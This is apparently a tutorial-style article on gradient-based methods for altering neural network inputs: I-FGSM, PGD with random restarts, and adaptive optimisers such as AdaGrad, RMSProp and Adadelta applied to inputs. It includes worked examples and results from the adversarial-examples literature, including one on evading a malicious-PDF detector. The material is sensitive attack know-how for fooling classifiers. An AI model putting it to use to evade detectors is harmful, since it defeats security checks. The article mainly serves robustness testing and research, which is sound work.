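# Iterative FGSM, Adadelta and Adam as methods for changing the inputs of neural networks

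## Gradients that change the input instead of the weights

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), Adadelta and Adam are rules for adjusting a list of numbers step by step to raise or lower a quantity computed from them. Adadelta and Adam were developed for training neural networks, where the numbers are the network's weights. People who attack or test a trained network leave the weights alone and use such rules to adjust the input, such as the pixel values of an image. The result may be a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that the network mislabels, or an input that exposes a fault in the software that runs the network.

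All three methods start from the input gradient, which is the derivative of some output of the network with respect to each component of its input. I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each derivative and takes a step of fixed size, whereas Adadelta and Adam scale each component's step using its past gradients.

### Training and input search

A network computes its output from an input x and a set of weights θ. Its loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two uses of the loss side by side:

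- Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ, with the data fixed.
- Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + r, y) over a small change r, with θ fixed.

The loss is only one possible objective. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) maximises the output f of a single neuron. It keeps the parameters frozen and repeats the step x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size, until the input strongly activates the neuron. For a whole class, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximised the raw class score instead of the probability, because a search can raise the probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. Maximising the probability also produced less recognisable pictures.

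Optimizing the input instead of the weights takes only a tiny change in code. A course handout by Fleuret, *Optimizing inputs*, gives Adam the image where a training script would give it the weights, and 250 steps then raise an image classifier's output for "paper towel". The handout also applies plain gradient descent to photographs, negating the loss so that each step tries to increase it. The classifier at first correctly labels one photograph as a Weimaraner, but the label changes to Labrador retriever after two steps, brush kangaroo after five, and sundial from the seventh step onwards. The total change to the photograph has about 1% of the magnitude of the image.

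Whether a change of that size alters the label depends mostly on its direction, which the gradient supplies. Fleuret drew 1,000 random images at twice the distance from the original and saw no change of label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors in one small network. Changes found by optimisation, with an average distortion of only 0.058, reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

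### How backpropagation reaches the input

Backpropagation is the procedure that computes derivatives in a network by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write out the result for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron k adds up the inputs with weights v_ki, adds a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to give an output u_k. The final output g is the sigmoid of the sum of the u_k with weights w_k, again plus a constant. The derivative with respect to input i is then

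∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · Σ_k w_k · u_k(1 − u_k) · v_ki

A forward pass computes g and every u_k. The backward pass starts with g(1 − g), the slope of the last sigmoid. It multiplies this by w_k to reach hidden neuron k, by u_k(1 − u_k) to pass through that neuron's sigmoid, and by v_ki to reach input i. It then sums these products over k because input i feeds every hidden neuron.

Training instead needs the derivative with respect to the weight v_ki, which is g(1 − g) · w_k · u_k(1 − u_k) · x_i. Only the last factor differs. A program that can train a network can therefore compute the input gradient with almost no extra code, and Simonyan and colleagues obtain it for a full-size image classifier from a single backward pass. They interpret it as a local linear approximation, in which the class score near a given image behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the derivatives as the weights.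 A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore moves the score more than the same change to a pixel with a small one.

This interpretation holds only near the input at which the gradient was computed, so most methods take a step, recompute the gradient and step again. Computing the gradient also requires access to the model's weights, known as white-box access. An attacker without it can train a substitute model on similar data and use that model's gradient, as Biggio and colleagues did in their limited-knowledge scenario.

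### The search as a constrained problem

Without limits the search has an easy and useless answer, since it can replace the seed input (the unmodified input from which it starts) with something else entirely. The usual statement therefore adds two constraints. With x₀ for the seed, J for the objective and ε for the budget, the largest change allowed:

maximise J(x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and x within its valid range

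If an image's pixels run from 0 to 1, each pixel must stay in that range when the input is changed. Other data need different constraints. Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, where removing content is not feasible, so they mention a constraint that lets features only increase. Their attack lowers the detector's score as far as the budget permits. A file just past the decision boundary would also evade the detector, but a defender could catch it by shifting the threshold slightly.

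Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change r for which the network assigns a chosen wrong label l to x₀ + r, while all pixels stay between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x₀ + r, l) and searched for a value of the constant c at which the network gave the result the label l. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) uses the smallest-change version as its general description of the task. Minimising the change estimates the distance to the nearest error. Fixed-budget methods such as I-FGSM test whether an error exists within a stated distance.

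In both cases, finding a misclassified input proves that one exists for that seed, but an unsuccessful search doesn't rule one out. A neural network's objective generally has many local optima, and Biggio and colleagues point out that descent may end in a flat region, far from any training data, where the altered sample may or may not evade detection.

The budget also depends on how one measures the change. Two norms dominate this literature:

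- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any one component.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A budget for changing an input means little unless the norm is known. For an input with three components, the change (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of √0.03, about 0.173. The change (0.15, 0, 0) has a norm of 0.15 in both cases. An L-infinity budget of 0.12 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 budget of 0.16 allows only the second. The gap between the two norms of a spread-out change grows with the number of components. Changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8.

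### Attack and test case

Both attackers and testers can use the same search. Biggio and colleagues wrote theirs partly for classifier designers, who can widen the permitted distance and watch how detection degrades. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, the single-step method that I-FGSM extends) and the basic iterative method (another name for I-FGSM) among techniques for testing the security of machine-learning components. According to its overview table, FGSM needs little computation and produces low-quality examples, while the iterative method needs more and produces medium-quality ones.

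Besides an input, a test needs what software engineers call an oracle, a person or mechanism that decides whether the system's behaviour on that input is correct. The oracle for a sorting routine is trivial, since anyone can check whether the list is in order. Trained networks present an oracle problem because, as ETSI notes, not all expected results are known in advance. For example, a search may produce a new image whose correct label nobody has written down.

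Most attacks on classifiers assume that the changed input keeps the label of the seed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that, at least if the classes are well separated. The budget, which is the most that any pixel may change, therefore limits the search and also supports the claim that the original label still applies. With a larger budget, an attack finds more misclassifications, but each is less clearly an error.

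Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, about sixty times 1/255. They defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel roughly records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. That seems reasonable for digits, but it would be a poor argument for a loan application, where changing the applicant's income by a quarter of its range could well justify a different decision.

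ETSI describes substitutes, called pseudo-oracles, for cases where copying the label does not work. A result of "not a number" (NaN) signals a numerical error, whatever the correct answer is. Differential testing runs a second system with the same function and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, which may be in either system. Metamorphic testing checks a known relation between outputs, such as sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), without needing the correct value of either. Some of these checks can also serve as the search objective. For example, DeepXplore, a testing tool for neural networks, uses gradients to look for inputs on which models disagree.

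### A classifier with three inputs

A very small model is enough to show why the update rule matters. It has three inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and it computes the score

s = 2a − 0.2b + 0.02c

The model assigns the positive class if s is above 0. The seed is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), so s = 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.31, and the model labels the seed positive. The goal of the search is to change this label.

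The objective is the logistic loss for the positive label, log(1 + e^(−s)), which rises as the score s falls. At the seed, the loss is about 0.550. Its derivative with respect to s is −1/(1 + e^s), or about −0.423 there. The chain rule multiplies this by each coefficient of the score, giving an input gradient of about (−0.846, 0.0846, −0.00846). To raise the loss, the search should lower a, raise b and lower c.

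The plainest rule adds the gradient to the input after multiplying it by a step size, here 0.1:

| Component | Coefficient | Input gradient | Change | Effect on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | −0.846 | −0.0846 | −0.169 |
| b | −0.2 | 0.0846 | 0.00846 | −0.00169 |
| c | 0.02 | −0.00846 | −0.000846 | −0.0000169 |

The score falls to about 0.139, almost entirely because of the change in a. The third component, c, hardly changes, and if it were a pixel in an 8-bit image, rounding would erase the change. Each coefficient scales both the step and the step's effect on the score, so a coefficient 100 times larger produces 10,000 times the effect.

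Now suppose that the budget is 0.15 in the L-infinity norm, so a, b and c can each change by at most 0.15. A raw gradient step that changes a by the full 0.15 changes the input by (−0.15, 0.015, −0.0015). The score drops to about 0.007, which is still positive. The point (0.05, 0.65, 0.35) is within the same budget and is misclassified, with a score of −0.023. The raw step misses it because it changes b and c by much less than the budget allows. Repeated steps of size 0.1, with a held at its limit, cross the boundary on the sixth step. At that rate, c would need about 150 steps to change by 0.15.

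In this model c could contribute only 0.003 to the fall, so neglecting it matters little, but neglecting many weak components has a serious effect. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a linear score has n components with coefficients of average magnitude m, moving each component by ε in the helpful direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. If the model had a thousand more inputs like c, moving each of them by 0.15 would shift the score by 3. The raw step, again scaled so that a moves by 0.15, would move each of them by 0.0015, which would shift the score by 0.03.

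The raw gradient's second weakness is that its overall size depends on how confident the model is. At a score of 10, the factor of −0.423 shrinks to about −0.000045, and a step size of 0.1 moves even component a by less than 0.00001. *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial from AI Village, divides the gradient by its length so that each step covers a set distance, and reports a much greater success rate. However, component a still moves 100 times as far as component c. To change these proportions, a rule has to treat each component separately.

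## Iterative FGSM: fixed steps along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every component of the input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from a simplified version of the constrained problem. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps instead of one large one.

### One step to the edge of the budget

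Close to the seed x₀, the loss behaves almost like a linear function of the change r:

J(x₀ + r) ≈ J(x₀) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_n r_n

Here g is the input gradient at the seed. FGSM finds the r that makes the right-hand side largest when no component of r may exceed ε in size. Each term of the sum contains only one component of r, so each component has its own separate best value. The largest possible value of g_i r_i is ε|g_i|, and r_i reaches it by taking the full permitted size and the sign of g_i. The solution is

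x = x₀ + ε · sign(g)

where the sign is +1 for a positive derivative, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a derivative of zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |g_i|. The size of a derivative therefore affects how much its component contributes to the rise, but not how far the component should move.

Iterative FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because its budget is measured in the L-infinity norm. Under an L2 budget, the same linear function rises fastest along the gradient itself, so the L2 attacks in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) take normalised gradient steps. For example, to bring the three-input classifier's score to zero, a sign step needs a largest change of 0.140 and has a Euclidean length of 0.242, while a step along the raw gradient needs a largest change of 0.153 and has a length of 0.154.

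For this classifier, the linear approximation costs nothing. The loss always rises as the score falls, and the score is linear in the input, so the change that maximises the approximate loss also maximises the true one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression in general. With ε = 0.2, the signs (−, +, −) take the seed (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.7, 0.3):

s = 2(0) − 0.2(0.7) + 0.02(0.3) = −0.134

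The label changes from positive to negative. Component c, which the raw gradient step hardly moved, has now moved as far as a.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a logistic regression model that separated the 3s from the 7s in MNIST with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose to 99%. A deeper network, for which FGSM is only approximate, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. That is a reasonable reading, but the results don't show that one step finds the worst input within ε of the original.

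### Many small steps

The linear approximation may be poor at the edge of the budget even if it is good at the seed. Suppose a search can change a single component by d, with a budget of 0.2, and the loss is

J(d) = 2 − 100(d − 0.07)²

The loss is 1.51 at the seed and peaks at 2 when d = 0.07. Its slope at the seed is positive, so FGSM moves to d = 0.2, where the loss is 0.31 and the model's answer is better than it was before the attack. A step of 0.05 in the same direction would have raised the loss to 1.96.

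Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α. The result is I-FGSM, which starts at the seed and repeats

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇J(x)))

with a fresh gradient each time. The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range, which was 0 to 255 in their experiments. For a pixel that began at p, it raises any value below the larger of 0 and p − ε to that floor, and lowers any value above the smaller of 255 and p + ε to that ceiling. With ε = 16, a pixel that began at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255.

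"Adversarial examples in the physical world" set α = 1, so each step changed a pixel by at most one grey level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule was a heuristic, meant to let the image reach the maximum allowed change while keeping the computation manageable. At ε = 16, a pixel needs 16 steps in one direction to reach its limit. The other four allow for two steps in the wrong direction and two to undo them.

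On the three-input classifier, I-FGSM with α = 0.05 proceeds as follows:

| Step | a | b | c | Score s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.199 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.088 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.023 | 0.705 |

The score crosses zero on the third step, when the largest change is 0.15. A fourth step would reach the same point as FGSM with ε = 0.2, because the signs of this gradient never change. The only benefit of iterating here is that it can stop early, with a smaller change. In a deep network the signs can change between steps, so iterating can reach inputs that a single step would miss.

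So far the attack has only pushed the model away from the correct label. To steer it towards a chosen wrong label, the targeted form computes the loss for that label and lowers it:

x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇J(x, target)))

Kurakin and colleagues used the targeted form on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They chose as the target the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the original image, which for a dog might be an aeroplane. With only two classes, as in the three-input example, the targeted and untargeted forms take the same steps.

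Their comparison used the Inception v3 classifier and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets added little until ε = 32. Accuracy then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where people could not recognise the altered images either. I-FGSM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48 and stopped improving beyond that. The least-likely-class version made the model misclassify most images even with a small budget.

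### How far the steps can reach

*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to keep I-FGSM within its budget. One is to set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The total movement then cannot exceed ε, so clipping is needed only to keep the input in its valid range. However, a component reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With ε = 0.2 and four steps of 0.05, a component that moves up three times and down once ends 0.1 above its starting value, which is half the budget.

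The alternative is to use a larger α and clip. A component can then make up for steps in the wrong direction, and components that have reached their limit stay there while others continue. Most published settings do this, though they differ widely in how much extra movement they allow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used several settings for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) set the step size to a fraction of the budget so that it could vary the budget from 0.1 to 1. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does the same with a larger fraction, and describes its choice as consistent with common practice in robustness evaluation. The last column below gives the greatest distance that a component could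 travel without clipping, divided by the budget.

| Setting | Budget | Step size | Steps | Reach ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule α = ε/T | ε | ε/T | T | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* | ε | 2ε/40 | 40 | 2 |
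| Mądry and colleagues, hardest CIFAR-10 test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | ε | 0.25ε | 20 | 5 |

A larger step makes the search less precise, because it can stop only at points that are farther apart. In the one-variable example, steps of 0.05 get within 0.02 of the peak, but steps of 0.2 miss it entirely.

### Random starts and restarts

Mądry and colleagues describe repeated FGSM as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss. Projection moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it, which for an L-infinity budget is the same as clipping. Their attack differs from I-FGSM in that it starts from a random point, drawn uniformly from within the budget around the seed.

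The name PGD usually implies this random start, but not always. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* uses the name for an attack that starts with no change to the input. The random start is optional in CleverHans, a software library of reference attacks, according to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018). Anyone comparing published results for "PGD" should check whether each attack used a random start, as well as its step size.

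I-FGSM always gives the same result for the same seed and settings. If the loss has several peaks within the budget, it can find only the one that the path from the seed leads to. Random starts lead to different peaks, so an attacker can run the search many times (these runs are called restarts) and keep the best result. The three-input classifier would not need restarts, since every path leads to the same corner of the permitted region. A random start can also lengthen the path. With a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, a pixel that starts at the wrong limit is 16 away from the right one, but seven steps of 2 cover only 14.

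On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and keeping the best of 20 runs reduced it to 90.4%. With 100 steps per run, the figures were 91.8% and 89.3%. Twenty runs need 20 times as many gradient computations, but they reveal that the network is vulnerable on another two to three percent of the images, where the single run failed. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because the search then explores more of the input space.

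Additional restarts probably help only up to a point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images. The runs ended at inputs about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist, and tests on five images cannot rule them out.

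The repeated steps matter much more than the random start. In the same work, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training was 92.7% accurate on clean images and 27.5% accurate under FGSM. Adding a small random change before the single step lowered accuracy to 19.6%, while seven steps of PGD lowered it to 1.2%. Against a network trained on PGD examples, the random change weakened FGSM, raising accuracy from 51.7% to 55.9%.

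A network that they trained on FGSM examples was 90.9% accurate under FGSM, compared with 87.4% on clean images and 0% under PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, call higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to construct the altered image, and a model trained on such images can learn to exploit regularities in how they were made. High accuracy under a single-step attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, particularly if the model was trained on that attack.

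### Printed and photographed images

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) tested whether altered images would still fool Inception v3 after being printed and photographed, and found that a single step did better than several. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that the update rule affects the kind of change made to an image as well as its strength.

Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images for each combination of method and budget. They printed clean and altered versions side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, and cropped the pictures automatically using QR codes in the corners. They did not carefully control the angle, distance or lighting, because they wanted variation in these to be able to destroy the attack. They discarded photos in which the software did not find all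 four QR codes, usually 3% to 6% of the total.

Their main measure was the destruction rate. It counts the images that the model labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and gives the share of these that the model labelled correctly again in the photograph. They measured it on randomly chosen images and on a preselected set, in which the model classified every clean image correctly and every altered image wrongly with at least 80% confidence. The results for ε = 16 were:

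| Method | Accuracy on altered files, random images | Accuracy on their photographs, random images | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the methods. The least-likely-class attack was almost perfect on the digital files, but the model classified most of its photographed images correctly. Clean images in that group were 71.1% accurate once photographed, so the attack lowered accuracy by only about 11 points. FGSM kept nearly all its effect. It also had the lowest destruction rate of the three at each smaller budget tested, although at ε = 4 on random images its rate was 46.7%, not far below I-FGSM's 52.4%.

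Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods make subtler changes, which depend on the exact values of many pixels in combination, and that printing and photography disturb these values. The results for the preselected images, which fooled the model with high confidence, support this explanation. These images survived better with FGSM, as one would expect, but worse with the iterative methods, which suggests that the high confidence in the iterative case depended on fine detail.

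A further test on 1,000 images supports the same conclusion. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which alter the relations between neighbouring pixels, destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples.

A simpler explanation, which the experiment does not exclude, is that FGSM changes the image more overall within the same L-infinity budget, and a larger change should survive more damage. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full 16 levels, while the iterative methods leave some pixels short of the limit. The samples were also small, and the 12.5% for FGSM comes from roughly fifty images. None of the three attacks accounted for the camera, so Kurakin and colleagues presented their success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack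 could achieve.

### Why sign steps may not settle

The same feature that helps I-FGSM move weak components also makes it hard for the search to settle on a peak. For any derivative other than zero, sign(g_i) = g_i/|g_i|, so an I-FGSM step can be written as a gradient step:

α · sign(g_i) = (α/|g_i|) · g_i

Each component has its own effective step size, α/|g_i|, which grows as its derivative shrinks. At the seed of the three-input classifier, with α = 0.05, the effective step sizes are about 0.059 for a, 0.59 for b and 5.9 for c. These differences cancel the differences in the derivatives, so all three components move by 0.05.

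Near a smooth peak, however, the derivatives approach zero, so ordinary gradient ascent takes smaller steps, while I-FGSM's steps stay the same size. In the one-variable example with α = 0.05, I-FGSM first moves from 0 to 0.05. The slope is still positive there, so the second step goes to 0.10, past the peak at 0.07. The slope is now negative, so the third step returns to 0.05, and the search keeps alternating between these two points. Gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate that also takes it to 0.05 on the first step would continue to 0.064 and then 0.068.

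Tao and colleagues made this comparison in *Adapting Step-size* and noted that standard convergence proofs do not cover a step size that depends only on the current gradient. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) states that such a step size prevents convergence even for convex objectives, where every local minimum is also a global minimum.

The oscillation in the one-variable example is fairly harmless, because the search stays within α of the peak and a smaller α brings it closer. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, constructed a worse case. They studied sign steps for training, where the aim is to minimise, but minimising f is the same as maximising −f. Their function of two variables is

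f(x₁, x₂) = c|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with c between 0 and 1

Its minimum is 0, at the origin. The search starts at (1, 1), where f = 2c. As long as x₁ + x₂ is positive, the derivatives are:

- (c + 1, c − 1) if x₁ is larger than x₂, with signs (+, −);
- (c − 1, c + 1) if x₂ is larger than x₁, with signs (−, +).

Every sign step therefore raises one variable and lowers the other by the same amount. Their sum stays at 2, so f cannot fall below 2c. Reaching the origin would require lowering both variables. The term c in each component of the gradient would do this on its own, but the larger terms +1 and −1 always determine the signs.

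With c = 0.5 and steps of 0.1, the sign search alternates between (1, 1) and (0.9, 1.1), and f alternates between 1.0 and 1.2. Raw gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 go from (1, 1) to (0.85, 1.05) and then to (0.9, 0.9), where f = 0.9. They continue to zigzag and reach the origin after 20 steps. Smaller or shrinking steps do not help the sign search, because steps of any size leave the sum of the coordinates at 2.

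Limiting how much each variable may change doesn't help either. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), where f = 0.5. I-FGSM still never gets below f = 1.0, and a single FGSM step goes to (0.5, 1.5) or (1.5, 0.5), where f = 2.

The example depends on how the sign of zero is defined, because the two variables are equal at (1, 1) and the function has a kink there. Karimireddy and colleagues' argument works if the sign of zero counts as +1 or −1. If it counts as 0, as in most software, both derivatives at (1, 1) equal c and the search moves straight toward the origin. A search that starts slightly off the diagonal, such as at (1.03, 0.97) with steps of 0.1, gets stuck under either convention.

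*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Karimireddy and colleagues' work as proof that sign methods fail even in simple convex settings. That is correct for the settings in question, but Karimireddy and colleagues also note that sign steps can converge when the function is smooth and the gradient is exact or has well-behaved noise. Their other counterexamples need noisy gradients. In one, the derivative is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so the average is positive but the sign is usually negative, and the search drifts the wrong way. An attack on a fixed network normally computes an exact gradient, so this problem arises only if the objective itself involves randomness. Many networks are not smooth, though, because they use units whose output changes slope abruptly.

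It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise steadily and level off within a small number of PGD steps, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that it levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets tested. A plateau is reassuring but doesn't prove that the search has found a peak, because f also stops improving in the two-variable example, at twice the value of the best point within the budget.

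*The Power of Decaying Steps* gives more direct evidence of a problem. It reports tests in which I-FGSM altered images using the gradients of one classifier, ResNet-50, to fool another, Inception v3. The success rate fell from 37.1% with two iterations to 15.5% with 20. The paper attributes the fall to overshooting and oscillation, and proposes step sizes that can only shrink. But in its main comparison, with ten iterations, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images, so the method was evidently not failing on the model whose gradients it used. The images may instead have become too specific to that model. If the step size was ε/T, as in the paper's definition of I-FGSM, more iterations also meant smaller steps, which should have reduced the oscillation.

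Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy, error feedback, scales the signs by the average absolute value of the intended step's components, stores the difference between the intended and the actual step, and adds it to the next one. In the two-variable example with c = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the intended first step subtracts (0.15, −0.05), and the actual step subtracts (0.1, −0.1). The remainder, (0.05, 0.05), lies in the direction that was lost by taking only the signs, and it is added to the next step. They also describe sign methods as approximations of Adam, which likewise carries information about past gradients from one step to the next.

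## Adadelta and Adam: steps scaled by past gradients

AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adadelta and Adam set the step for each component using a running record of its past gradients. The published formulas subtract the step, because training lowers a loss. The versions below add it and leave out the clipping. All four rules treat each component separately, so the formulas describe a single component, where x is its value, g_t is its derivative at step t, and α is the step size.

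### AdaGrad

Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011) introduced AdaGrad in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* to help models learn from features that are very predictive but seldom appear. It divides each derivative by the root of the sum of all squared derivatives so far:

x ← x + α · g_t / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_t²)

In practice the denominator also includes a small constant, the stabiliser κ, which prevents division by zero. Papers usually call it ε.

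At the first step the denominator is |g₁|, so the component moves by α in the direction of the sign of g₁, as in I-FGSM. If the derivative then stays constant, the following steps are α/√2, α/√3 and so on. On the three-input classifier with α = 0.05, each component moves by 0.050, 0.036, 0.030 and 0.027 in the first four steps. The score crosses zero on the fourth step, when the largest total change to any component is 0.143. With I-FGSM, it crossed zero on the third step, with a largest change of 0.15.

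AdaGrad behaves better than I-FGSM near a peak. In the one-variable example, the loss peaks at 0.07 and I-FGSM alternates between 0.05 and 0.10. AdaGrad with the same α moves to 0.050, then 0.064, then 0.068. The derivative falls from 14 to 4 to 1.3 while the denominator barely changes, so the steps shrink with the derivative.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (December 2025) shows how closely the two rules are related. It writes AdaGrad with an average instead of a sum:

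x ← x + α_t · g_t / √v_t, where v_t = (g₁² + … + g_t²)/t

With α_t = α/√t, this is the same as the formula above. Now suppose that v_t holds only the current squared derivative, g_t². Then

g_t / √v_t = g_t / |g_t| = sign(g_t)

and the update is x ← x + α_t · sign(g_t). With a constant α_t this is the I-FGSM step, so I-FGSM is AdaGrad without a record of earlier steps. An earlier version of the identity, which Tao and colleagues gave in *Adapting Step-size*, sets v_t to g_t²/t instead. The two factors of √t then cancel, leaving a constant step even with AdaGrad's shrinking α/√t.

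The 2025 paper uses the identity to motivate its own attack, AdaMI, which it tests separately. The identity doesn't show that a longer record makes a better attack.

AdaGrad sums all past squared gradients without discounting old ones, which causes the two problems that Zeiler (2012) set out to solve in *ADADELTA*. The sum can only grow, so the steps eventually become too small to matter, and large early gradients keep later steps small for the rest of the run. For example, if a component's derivative is 10 at the first step and 0.1 at each of the next hundred, its last step is only about 0.01α.

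A search over inputs often lasts only ten or twenty steps, so this decay has less time to do harm. An attack on a confident classifier also tends to start with small gradients that grow as the score approaches the boundary, whereas AdaGrad suffers most when gradients start large and then shrink.

### RMSProp's moving average

RMSProp, which *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) traces to a lecture that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2012, replaces the sum with a moving average:

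v_t = βv_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t²

x ← x + α · g_t / √v_t

The decay rate β lies between 0 and 1, and v starts at 0. Each step multiplies the weight of every older gradient by β, so old gradients fade. After one derivative of 10 and then a hundred of 0.1, RMSProp with β = 0.9 takes a step of 0.99α, compared with 0.01α for AdaGrad.

The average makes the first step too large. Because v starts at 0, the first average is only (1 − β)g₁², so the first step is α/√(1 − β) instead of α. This is 3.2α for β = 0.9 and 31.6α for β = 0.999. On the three-input classifier, a nominal step size of 0.05 with β = 0.9 produces a first step of 0.158. This step changes the label, but a budget of 0.15 would not allow the change.

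A few oversized steps may do little damage during a long training run, although Kingma and Ba (2014) found in *Adam* that such steps often made training diverge when β was close to 1. In an attack, the first step can change the input by the full amount allowed.

### Adadelta and the missing step size

Zeiler's Adadelta uses the same moving average of squared gradients but removes α. It keeps a second average, of the squared changes it has already made, and uses that to set the scale of the next change:

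E_t = ρE_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)g_t²

Δ_t = g_t · √(D_{t−1} + κ) / √(E_t + κ)

D_t = ρD_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)Δ_t²

x ← x + Δ_t

E is the average of squared gradients and D is the average of squared changes. Both start at 0 and use the decay rate ρ. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), people traditionally describe Adadelta as having no learning rate because it uses past changes to calibrate future ones.

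Zeiler justified the extra average with an argument about units. Suppose x is a pixel value in grey levels and the loss has no units. The derivative of the loss then has units of "per grey level", so a plain gradient step can be added to x only if α has units of grey levels squared. AdaGrad divides the gradient by a quantity with the same units, so its update without α has no units.

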